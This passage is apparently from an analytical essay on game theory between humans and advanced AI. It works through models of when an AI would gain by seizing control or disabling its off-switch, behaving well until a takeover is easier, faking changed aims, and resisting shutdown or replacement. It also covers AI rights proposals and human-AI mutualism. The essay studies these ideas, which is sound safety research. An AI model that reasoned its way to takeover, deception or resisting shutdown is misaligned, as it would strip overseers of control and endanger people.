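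Recent tests suggest that language models can read strategies well enough to make such games practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled the other names in the code. They then had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition, cooperative and deceptive agents could each form a stable population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both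 in a more complex game.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in prose rather than code. In each encounter, one party could share a sum equally or keep all of it, and a language model read both parties' strategies to decide what that party would do. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared only with parties that would share with it, and the least successful always took everything. Two cooperative strategies differed in how they treated parties that always share. One took from them because their generosity rewards exploiters. The other protected them by taking from anyone who would take from them. Parties using these two strategies therefore took from each other, although each could read the other's reasons. In simulations with strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting populations ended with the first norm established and the unconditional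 sharers gone. In the rest, the protective norm became established and the unconditional sharers survived.

### Improvements that leave the dispute open

Parties that can't agree on a standard may still agree to make failure less harmful. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if it guarantees that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have turned out.

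*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The answer may depend on who would give way in Chicken. Now suppose they choose instead between Chicken and a version in which every outcome pays each player a dollar more. If they would play both versions the same way, the second is better for both, whoever gives way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes that players play two games the same way when the games have the same structure and neither has an option that is always worse than another.

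A and B could apply the idea to their pie by agreeing that if their claims conflict, each gets what the other did not claim. With claims of 0.8 and 0.5, A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2, and they throw away the other 0.3. Both do better than they would with nothing, and neither has to accept the other's standard. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a similar procedure called "renegotiation". Each program first computes what it would do by default. If the result would be wasteful and both programs can renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

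However, the improvement is safe only if the agreement doesn't change what the parties claim. Under this rule, A loses nothing by insisting on 0.8. If B gives way, A gets 0.8, and if B also insists, A gets 0.5, the same as if A had given way. B has no reason to give way either. Both may therefore always insist and waste 0.3 of the pie, even if the risk of getting nothing would have persuaded one of them to compromise without the rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having the parties act through delegates whose payoffs they alter, so that the new game has the same structure as the old one and the delegates play it the same way. Each party must then be able to trust that the other has given its delegate the agreed instructions.

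A and B would also both rather eat the remaining 0.3 than throw it away, but they would again need a standard for dividing it.

### Changing one's own aims

An AI might be able to remove a conflict by changing what it wants. An agent normally has good reason not to do this, because acting on new aims would probably serve its present aims less well. But the change may be worthwhile if other agents can see it and treat the AI better as a result.

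The rising power in the previous section could not credibly promise to accept 0.3 of the prize, because it could later expect 0.72 from a war. If it were an AI that could change its utility function, it could add a penalty for breaking its word that is larger than the 0.42 it would gain. It would then keep the promise, and a rival that could verify the change would have no reason to attack. Measured by its original utility function, the AI would get 0.60 instead of 0.32.

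Two agents could go further and adopt the same objective, which would make their interaction a common-payoff game. But they would have to agree on how much weight to give each of their original aims. In the pie example, maximizing a weighted sum of the two utilities gives the whole pie to B if A's weight is below 0.8 and to A if it is above. Equal weights therefore give B everything, as the largest-sum standard does, and A would have no reason to agree without some other compensation.

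An AI can also become a tougher bargainer by changing its aims. If A visibly came to prefer getting nothing to any share below 0.8, B would have to choose between 0.2 and nothing. But if B had already made itself prefer nothing to any share below 0.5, they could no longer reach an agreement.

Other agents also have reason to doubt that the change is real or will last. An AI would serve its original aims even better if it could fake the change convincingly or secretly arrange to reverse it later. Trained systems are opaque, so other agents would find it hard to verify a promise based on new objectives.

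Competition could push such changes far enough to erode the AI's original aims. If many AI systems needed allies to survive, each might gain an advantage by giving slightly more weight to being a good ally and slightly less to what it originally wanted. Without an agreement to limit this, little might remain of those aims, including any concern for humans that developers had given the systems.

An AI has a reason to change its aims in these ways only if it depends on how others treat it. If it could get what it wanted without their help and had nothing to fear from them, it would do better to keep its original aims.

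## Whether a powerful AI gains by seizing control

An AI has reason to be a reliable partner to humans while it depends on them, but it would no longer depend on them if it could take control. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a takeover would benefit an AI whose operators can switch it off. Takeover here means any action that permanently ends the operators' power to stop the AI, such as disabling its off-switch.

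### A model of takeover

The AI earns a reward of 1 in each time step in which it runs. As long as humans are in control, they shut it down for good with probability p in each step, and after that it earns nothing. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ, which plays the same role as δ in repeated games. An AI that never takes over can therefore expect a total of

1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An AI that takes over at once pays a one-time cost C and earns no reward in that step. It then earns 1 in every later step, with no risk of shutdown, so its total is γ/(1 − γ) − C. Takeover is the better choice if

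C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, never taking over is worth 50.25 and a takeover with no penalty is worth 99. The AI therefore gains by taking over if the penalty is below 48.75, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if there were no penalty and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent per step, because the reward it would miss during the takeover matters more to it than its later safety.

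These are the results for different discount factors when the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent:

| Discount factor | Value of never taking over | Value of a free takeover | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.00 | None |
| 0.95 | 16.81 | 19.00 | 2.19 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.00 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999.00 | 908.01 |

Patience supports takeover here, although it supported cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects in that game gains once and loses in every later round, whereas an AI that seizes control loses once and gains in every later step. Humans also have no later round in which to punish the AI, so the folk theorem no longer applies.

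Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which C is enormous, because its objective heavily penalises harming or disobeying humans. Such an AI never takes over, but this follows from the assumption. The formula is more informative about an AI with a moderate aversion to takeover. At a discount factor of 0.99, an aversion worth 49 steps of reward would be enough to stop it. At 0.999, it would have to be worth 909 steps. An aversion that restrains one AI may therefore be too weak to restrain a more patient one.

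### Changing the assumptions

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but it might fail and leave the AI with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, an attempt that sacrifices no reward is worth 99 times the chance of success. This exceeds 50.25, the value of not attempting a takeover, only if the chance is above 51 per cent. If the attempt also means giving up 10 steps of reward, the chance must be above 61 per cent. An AI that doubted it would win might therefore not attempt a takeover, even if it cared nothing for humans.

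The AI might also wait for a better chance. Suppose an attempt has no cost, and its chance of success is 40 per cent now but will be 90 per cent in ten steps. Trying now is worth 39.6, which is less than the 50.25 from never trying. Waiting ten steps and then trying is worth about 82, even allowing for the risk that humans shut the AI down first. Saklakov rules this out by holding the cost and the chance of success fixed, so the AI tries to take over either at once or never. If an AI's abilities are growing, its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

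The model also leaves out any gains from working with humans. If a takeover ended trade with humans, that trade would have to raise the AI's reward during peace by about 97 per cent to make a free takeover unattractive. The figure is so high because a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step halves the value of peace. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, a rise of about 9 per cent would be enough.

If the AI faces no risk of shutdown, it has no incentive to seize control. Peace is then worth 100 and a free takeover 99, because the AI loses one step's reward while taking over. Avoiding shutdown is its only reason to take over in this model, since Saklakov gives it no use for the land, energy or computers that humans control. If seizing them raised its reward by slightly more than 1 per cent in every later step, a free takeover would again be worth more than peace. An AI with an insatiable goal would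 probably have such a use for them, so a promise not to shut it down would not be enough to keep the peace.

Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. If it would gain or break even, Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists, because humans will expect a takeover and shut the AI down first.

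But this argument keeps the risk of shutdown, p, the same whatever humans choose. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, p would be 0. Even a selfish AI would then prefer peace, with a payoff of 100 rather than 99, and trust and cooperation would be an equilibrium. However, humans who trust the AI could later change their minds, and the AI has little reason to believe a promise never to use an off-switch that still works.

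Humans would also struggle to find out whether a particular AI would lose by taking over. An exact answer requires working out the AI's best plan with and without a takeover. Saklakov cites results showing that such problems are intractable in general when the environment is complex and partly hidden.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Saklakov also claims more broadly that almost any misaligned AI would gain from taking over, whatever its goal. This claim draws on theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues about power, which they define roughly as an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The theorems concern optimal policies, meaning plans that earn as much reward as possible. Stavrianos, whom Turner supervised, summarises them as showing that a single agent following an optimal policy tends to seek power.

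Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown or go on to any one of three other final states. If we assign rewards to the four states at random, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore the best choice in a quarter of cases, and the AI does better to avoid it in the rest. With 99 alternatives, it would do better to avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of cases. This holds even if the AI gets no reward for survival itself. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments with suitable symmetries.

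"Most" here means most of the possible reward functions, and developers do not choose reward functions at random. There can also be many exceptions, such as the quarter of reward functions in the example that favour shutdown. Saklakov nevertheless treats these exceptions as having probability zero, and credits this stronger result to Turner's team in one footnote and to another team's paper about off-switches in a second footnote.

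An AI that avoids shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so might still accept a risk of shutdown when avoiding it requires a large sacrifice. By Saklakov's own formula, a misaligned AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step would accept that risk if the cost of takeover were more than 3.74. In the small example, the AI avoids shutdown by going somewhere else, without taking anything from anyone.

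Turner has since warned against applying such results too directly to trained systems. In a later note on Stavrianos's article, Turner objects to describing reward as an incentive. Reward changes the AI's internal workings during training, but the finished system doesn't necessarily try to obtain it. A theorem about policies that maximise reward may therefore not describe what a trained AI will do.

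Even if an AI seeks power, other agents need not lose any. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), midco and TurnTrout (the online names of Stavrianos and Turner) studied when one player's power comes at another's expense. Roughly, they measure a player's power by the most it could get given what the others are doing. They proved that if the payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' power adds up to that total in every equilibrium, so one player can have more power only if another has less.

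In matching pennies, the players' payoffs add up to 0. If the row player always shows heads, the column player can win a coin every time, so its power is 1. At the equilibrium, where both choose at random, neither can exploit the other and each has a power of 0. In the driving game, the drivers gain power together. If both choose sides at random, each can expect at most 0.5, but if both keep to the left, each gets 1.

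The interests of humans and AI partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can get up to 5 if the other cooperates but at most 1 if the other defects. Moving from conflict to cooperation therefore gives both agents more power, but part of this is the power to exploit the other.

### The default conflict under current law

Agents that could betray each other often rely on law to make cooperation safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that current law instead makes cooperation between humans and AI unsafe. They consider a moderately powerful AI with its own goals, which has some chance of escaping human control but would risk losing everything in a conflict.

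The law treats such an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would support the company, so the AI would have reason to treat humans in general as a threat. Each side would also try to disable the other permanently, since a limited attack would invite retaliation. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice like this:

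| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking a peaceful party has a payoff of 5,000 because the attacker can use what the victim would have consumed. If both attack, they destroy most of what they are fighting over. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

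The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein use the prisoner's dilemma because it is the most familiar model of lawless conflict and the hardest to escape, but they accept that the real situation might be a stag hunt or a game of Chicken. The table therefore shows what the law would have to overcome in a bad case, but doesn't show that this case is likely.

### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

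Shutdown was the AI's only reason to fight in Saklakov's model, so an obvious remedy is to forbid it. Suppose the law gave AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed without need. Humans could still exploit a protected AI by making it work almost entirely for them. With this right, Salib and Goldstein's payoffs become:

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
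| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the only equilibrium, humans exploit the AI and it obeys, because obeying gives it 1,500 and attacking gives it 1,000. Strangely, if humans left the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

The arrangement also works only for certain payoffs. The right in effect gives the AI part of the 5,000 that humans would get from an unopposed attack. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, in which case it will attack. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could meet both conditions.

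An AI might also doubt that the right would last. Humans give something up whenever they respect it, so they would always be tempted to repeal it. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have another reason to act while they still could. This is the commitment problem that arises whenever power shifts.

### Trade in many small steps

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which would let humans and AI create something new together. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals.

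Without enforceable contracts, even a simple sale is a prisoner's dilemma, because the seller could keep both the money and the goods. Salib and Goldstein use the standard payoffs, in which each party gets 3 if both keep the bargain, and a party that cheats an honest one gets 5. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating an honest party brings only 2, so both parties do better to keep the bargain. A court could enforce thousands of small sales this way, but it could not enforce a single sweeping promise never to attack, because a successful attacker could destroy the court.

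The contracts are worth having only if the AI also has the other two rights, to own property and to sue. Without property rights, someone could seize whatever the AI earned. If it couldn't sue, humans could destroy it without consequence, and their offers would amount to threats.

Trade can continue as long as neither side attacks. Each party earns 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds it has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from an unopposed attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do better to keep trading, and that this gives humans a selfish reason to respect the AI's rights.

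But the calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would only increase the number of rounds trade needs to match an attack, but sometimes no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth only 300. Trade would have to bring in 50 per round to match an immediate 5,000. At 3 per round, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9994. Trade would compare better if the gains from an attack also arrived gradually.

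The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that had earned 3,000 would therefore gain only 2,000 by attacking. In reality, it might keep its earnings and take another 5,000. Only the prospect of future trade would then give it a reason not to attack. If both parties knew which round was the last, trade could break down as cooperation does in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

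Trade that is worth more than an attack turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. How sure each party must be that the other will trade depends on how much the trade is worth:

| Total value of trade to each party | Confidence needed to choose trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

After 1,667 rounds, trade is worth just enough to make peace possible in principle, but a party with even slight doubts about the other would still attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could reduce those doubts. They recommend granting the rights early, while humans can still force AI systems to work for them and have no need to bargain. Humans would show that they intended to cooperate by giving something up when they didn't have to.

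There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies differed far less in ability than humans and a powerful AI might.

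Rights could also increase the danger. An AI that earns money can buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and might eventually become strong enough to attack without risk. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve itself without human oversight or invest in weapons, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it the right to privacy and the right to copy itself, since its copies might soon outnumber humans. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or the right to trade, which would deter it only because the rights had given it something to lose.

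They also suggest that humans keep some way to make an attack worse for the AI, such as an off-switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Whether this discourages an attack depends on when humans would use it. If they might shut the AI down at any time, it gains by disabling the switch, as in Saklakov's model, where the risk of shutdown is what makes takeover attractive. A switch that humans would use only in response to an attack makes attacking worse for the AI without making peace more dangerous, but the AI would have to believe that they would use it only then.

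The proposal's main limit is that the stronger party must still gain from the deal. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to respect human rights if humans could neither harm it nor offer it anything useful. They think this would require an extraordinarily powerful AI, because trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything. But that does not guarantee that humans would earn enough from trade to live on.

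### Shared law and shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans should care more about whether AI systems obey a common law than about whether they share human values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little work to offer and does not need to share the locals' tastes, but does need them to respect property. If AI systems used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have their own reasons to preserve it, and humans could live safely under it.

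Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a related case for giving AI systems legal freedom. An AI that is someone's property has no lawful way to pursue aims its owner dislikes, so it may have to deceive the owner or escape. If it could own things, make contracts and choose its work, it could pursue those aims peacefully and would have something to lose by rebelling.

Such arrangements can work even between people who disagree deeply. After Europe's wars of religion, guarantees of religious liberty let people with opposing beliefs live together without settling who was right. Democracy gives a defeated party a peaceful way back to power. But drug cartels often defend their property by force because no court will protect it. An AI would be in a similar position if humans would shut it down as soon as they found it.

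But laws that protect AI systems from each other need not protect humans. The systems could keep their promises to one another and still agree to divide up what humans own, which would make every one of them richer. Hanson's argument holds only if doing this would weaken their own property rights. Salib and Goldstein mention a case that only partly supports him. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, which damaged trade far beyond the victims, but the prospect of that damage did not prevent the seizures.

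AI systems might also come to shape the law, as companies do when they lobby for favourable rules. But companies have limits that AI systems might lack. The people who run companies need clean air and safe food, and a company can grow only as fast as it can hire and organise staff with aims of their own. An AI might need neither air nor food, and could expand by making copies of itself with identical aims.

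### Stag hunts and social contracts

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, describe a model by Totschnig that is a stag hunt from the start, whereas Salib and Goldstein's becomes one only after they add trade. In Totschnig's model, humans and an AI can each destroy the other, at least for a time. Both would prefer peace to dominance, but either might attack because it expects an attack. Totschnig concludes that humans should surrender first if they think it likely enough that the AI is willing to cooperate.

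Suppose humans value life with a friendly AI at 1, war at 0.4 and life under a hostile AI at 0. If war is the only alternative, they should surrender when the chance that the AI is friendly is above 40 per cent. If they could instead spend time building trust, and valued that at 0.7, they should surrender only when the chance is above 70 per cent. Surrender also leaves them no way to correct the mistake if the AI turns out to be hostile.

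Mossakowski and Grass similarly object that the model is too static, because each side moves only once and humans can't show that they are willing to cooperate. They propose that developers treat the AI more like a child they are bringing up, starting with close guidance and gradually handing over decisions as it shows that it is cooperative. The two sides would negotiate each step. Small steps limit what humans can lose at any one time. But an AI that expects to take over more easily later, like the one that gained by waiting ten steps, would have a strong reason to behave well until then.

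They also look for alternatives to the ordinary equilibrium, in which each agent pursues its own payoff. One is the Berge equilibrium, in which each agent chooses what is best for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads both to cooperate, because cooperating gives the other agent 3 instead of 0. But each must know what the other wants, believe that the other is also trying to help, and be able to detect and punish betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass admit that current AI development meets none of these conditions. The concept describes how agents behave once they care for each other, but doesn't explain why a stronger AI would start to care.

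The parties could also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each follows a public signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, because neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that scientific assessments of risk or a jointly negotiated constitution could serve as such signals. Both hunters in a stag hunt could use a signal to coordinate on hunting the stag, but a signal could not sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Shared norms can therefore help humans and AI settle on peace only if each side already prefers mutual peace to attacking a peaceful partner.

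Finally, Mossakowski and Grass hope that an AI would adopt moral norms as its own and follow them even when it could gain by breaking them. Peace would then depend on the principles the AI acts on, and could last even if the AI no longer needed humans. But this is a form of alignment, and humans would again have to judge whether the AI held those norms or only behaved as if it did.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting an AI a crime and give the AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. The AI would also have duties, such as paying taxes and accepting legal liability. Sekatskaya argues that an AI under constant threat of deletion will pretend to share human values until it can escape. If its existence were secure, it would have less reason to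 risk a fight.

The right against deletion resembles the one that Salib and Goldstein reject as too weak. Property rights make it stronger, since the AI could then keep what it earned. But Sekatskaya still has to explain why an AI would honour the contract once it was stronger than humans, and gives several reasons. The AI might have come to value human welfare for its own sake. Several AI systems might need the contract for protection against each other, and so join humans in stopping any one that tried to take over. An AI trained on human culture might have a variety of goals instead of pursuing one above everything else. A war could also damage the power stations, chip factories and supply chains that the AI depended on.

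Saklakov's numbers show how strong these reasons would have to be. Even if the contract removed all risk of shutdown, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that could take over without losing any reward in the process would gain by doing so if human resources raised its reward by slightly more than 1 per cent. If the takeover lost it ten steps of reward by disrupting chip and power production, the resources would have to raise its reward by more than 11 per cent.

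Sekatskaya accepts that no contract can guarantee peace, and that an advanced AI might eventually automate all the physical work it relies on people to do. The AI would then lose less from disruption, and the contract would depend more on the AI's values and on whether other AI systems were willing to defend it.

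## What the weaker party is left with

Peace can leave a weak party worse off than if it had never met the strong one. Suppose a farmer who lives alone harvests 10 sacks of grain a year. A stronger neighbour who could burn half the crop moves in and offers to leave the fields alone in return for 4 sacks. The farmer accepts, because 6 sacks are better than 5. No grain goes to waste and both prefer the deal to a fight, but the farmer has 4 fewer sacks than before the neighbour arrived.

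If bargaining fails, the farmer gets 5 sacks (the disagreement point). The farmer would have 10 if the neighbour did not exist (the no-interaction baseline), but bargaining guarantees only the 5. Fearon showed that both sides usually have a settlement they prefer to war, but such a settlement can still ruin one of them.

### Justice between unequals

The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who follow them, and the strong would gain nothing by following them with creatures this weak.

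Hume thought animals were in this position. He added that Europeans' superiority over colonised peoples had tempted them to think the same of those peoples, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. The weak therefore cannot count on gentle treatment. He was more hopeful about women. He thought men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance.

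Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, based a moral theory on mutual advantage. In this theory, moral principles are the ones rational agents use when they cooperate "in ways beneficial to each", with every agent knowing its own strengths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier also required that nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. He meant worse off than they would be without any interaction, so the rule would forbid the neighbour's demand for 4 sacks.

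But the rule binds only parties who have a reason to cooperate. Each must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt the arrangement. *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark, 2009) explains why such theories usually assume that people are roughly equal in ability. People of far superior ability could exploit or exclude the rest, and would only lose by accepting rules that forbid it.

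John Rawls refused to call the result of such a bargain justice. He asked instead what principles people would choose if they did not know their own abilities. Their choice may show a strong party what is fair, but it gives a selfish one no reason to comply. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a theory based on mutual advantage can still require decent treatment for many animals. For example, if Bob will deal with Jane only when she respects his dog, the dog gains protection without any power of its own. That protection lasts only as long as Bob cares about the dog and Jane needs Bob.

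### A model of dependence

Many people hope that humans and AI will remain good for each other because each will need the other. Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism if each does better in it than it would alone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies the same test to humans and AI.

In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but more and more slowly. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.632. AI raises s, so humans then need only a share of 1/s to be as well off as before. If s is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

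The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a minimum share, x̄, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 (it can do nothing without humans) to 1 (it doesn't need them). The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to the human payoff, and it gives its own output the remaining weight, 1 − α.

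Suppose first that α is 0, so the AI does not care about humans. With all the resources and no human help it produces κθ. If it leaves humans a share x that keeps them working, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above 1/s. Both can therefore gain only if

θ < 1 − max(1/s, x̄).

With s = 4, the bound is at most 0.75. An AI with a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.5 would produce 5 alone, or 7 if it left humans 30 per cent of the resources, so both sides can gain. At an independence of 0.8 it would produce 8 alone, but only 7.5 if it left humans the quarter they need. If its capability were 1,000, all these outputs would be a hundred times larger and the comparisons would not change, so the result in this theorem depends on how much the AI needs humans, however capable it is.

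### Bargaining power and threats

Even if some division would leave both sides better off, humans may not get it. Mohseni uses a version of the Nash solution in which one side's gain can count for more than the other's. The AI's weight, p, stands for advantages such as patience and speed. An even weight of 0.5 gives the ordinary Nash solution. Suppose s is 4, θ is 0.5, and humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, which would leave them with 0.316:

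| AI's bargaining weight | Human share of resources | Human payoff (0.632 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 16.7% | 0.49 |
| Close to 1 | 9.5% | 0.32 |

In the last row, the AI offers humans barely more than they would get if the talks failed. It could do this even if it depended completely on them, as long as 9.5 per cent of the resources was enough to keep them working. If they needed 15 per cent, the AI would give them that much, and their payoff would be 0.45, which is still well below 0.632.

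Humans can also get a better deal by threatening to cause losses. Let γ be the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An uncaring AI will leave humans above their baseline only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than 1/s. If θ is 0.9 and s is 4, the AI's dependence contributes 0.1 and the total must exceed 0.25, so γ must be greater than 0.15. The emergency measures against chip production that Salib and Goldstein suggest would be a threat of this kind.

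A threat of a fixed size weakens as the AI becomes more capable. If humans could destroy 20 units of output, γ would be 0.2 for an AI with a capability of 100 but only 0.02 for one with a capability of 1,000. Peace that rests on threats alone is not mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

People also have leverage only if nobody can undercut them. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement payoff. In one computed example, 5 per cent of the population controls an input the AI depends on, such as computing. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 even when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the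 population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, the example shows how controlling chips could protect the people who control them and do little for others.

### Why comparative advantage may not be enough

Economists have a standard reason to expect that humans will still find work. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or clean 50 rooms in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or clean 5 rooms. The AI is better at both jobs, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to clean one room. If it gives the person one report for each room cleaned, the person gets 5 reports an hour instead of 1, and the AI gives up one report per room instead of two. Both gain because each does the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest, a principle called comparative advantage. The argument does not depend on the size of the gap in ability.

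However, the AI will never pay more than 10 reports an hour, since above that price it would do better to clean the rooms itself. The person can therefore earn at most 80 reports in an eight-hour day. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive used to cost 5 reports a day, but an AI could now use them to write 200. A landlord can then charge close to 200. The person's work is still worth buying, but the wages don't cover the cost of living, even at ten times what someone used to earn by writing reports all day.

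According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid work could survive because the total amount of AI is limited, but accepts an exception of this kind. If energy can be turned into more computing, starving humans to run more AI could be profitable. People who owned the land and energy would be safer, since they could use them to support themselves or collect rent. But their safety would depend on whether a much stronger party continued to respect their property, which is the question Hume raised.

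In Mohseni's model, humans have a comparative advantage whenever θ is below 1. If θ is 0.95, humans add 5 per cent to what the AI could produce. An AI with a capability of 100 would gain by leaving them 4 per cent of the resources if that kept them working, because it would produce 96 instead of 95. But with s = 4 the human payoff would be 0.15, less than a quarter of its level before AI. Humans would still accept if refusing left them with even less. Competition between AI systems to work with humans could raise the human share, but only to 5 per cent.

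### How much the AI must care

Once the AI neither needs humans nor fears them, they can stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Leaving humans the share 1/s costs the AI κ/s in output and gives them a payoff of 0.632. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κ/s. The alignment required is therefore at least

κ(1/s) / (κ(1/s) + 0.632).

With s = 4 and a capability of 10, the AI gives up 2.5 units of output, so it must weigh human welfare about four times as heavily as its own goal, an alignment of 0.80. At a capability of 100, it gives up 25 units and must weigh human welfare about forty times as heavily, an alignment of 0.98. These minimum alignments hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the alignment required is exactly κ/(κ + 0.368s), because the AI must still want to give humans more at the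 point where they reach the share they need.

| Capability (κ) | Lower bound, s = 4 | AI has all the bargaining power, s = 4 | AI has all the bargaining power, s = κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

In the last column, human productivity grows in step with the AI's capability, so humans need only a share of 1/κ. Giving them that share always reduces the AI's output by exactly one unit, and the requirement stays near 0.73. The conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI, without limit, compared with what it is worth to humans at the share they need. This is stronger than saying that the AI always wants more. The AI in the last column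 also always wants more, but the share humans need shrinks as fast as the AI gets better at using resources.

If the AI could use no more than 70 per cent of the resources, it would lose nothing by leaving humans a quarter, and the slightest concern for them would be enough to make it do so. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. If the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9, but none did if the value did not grow. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

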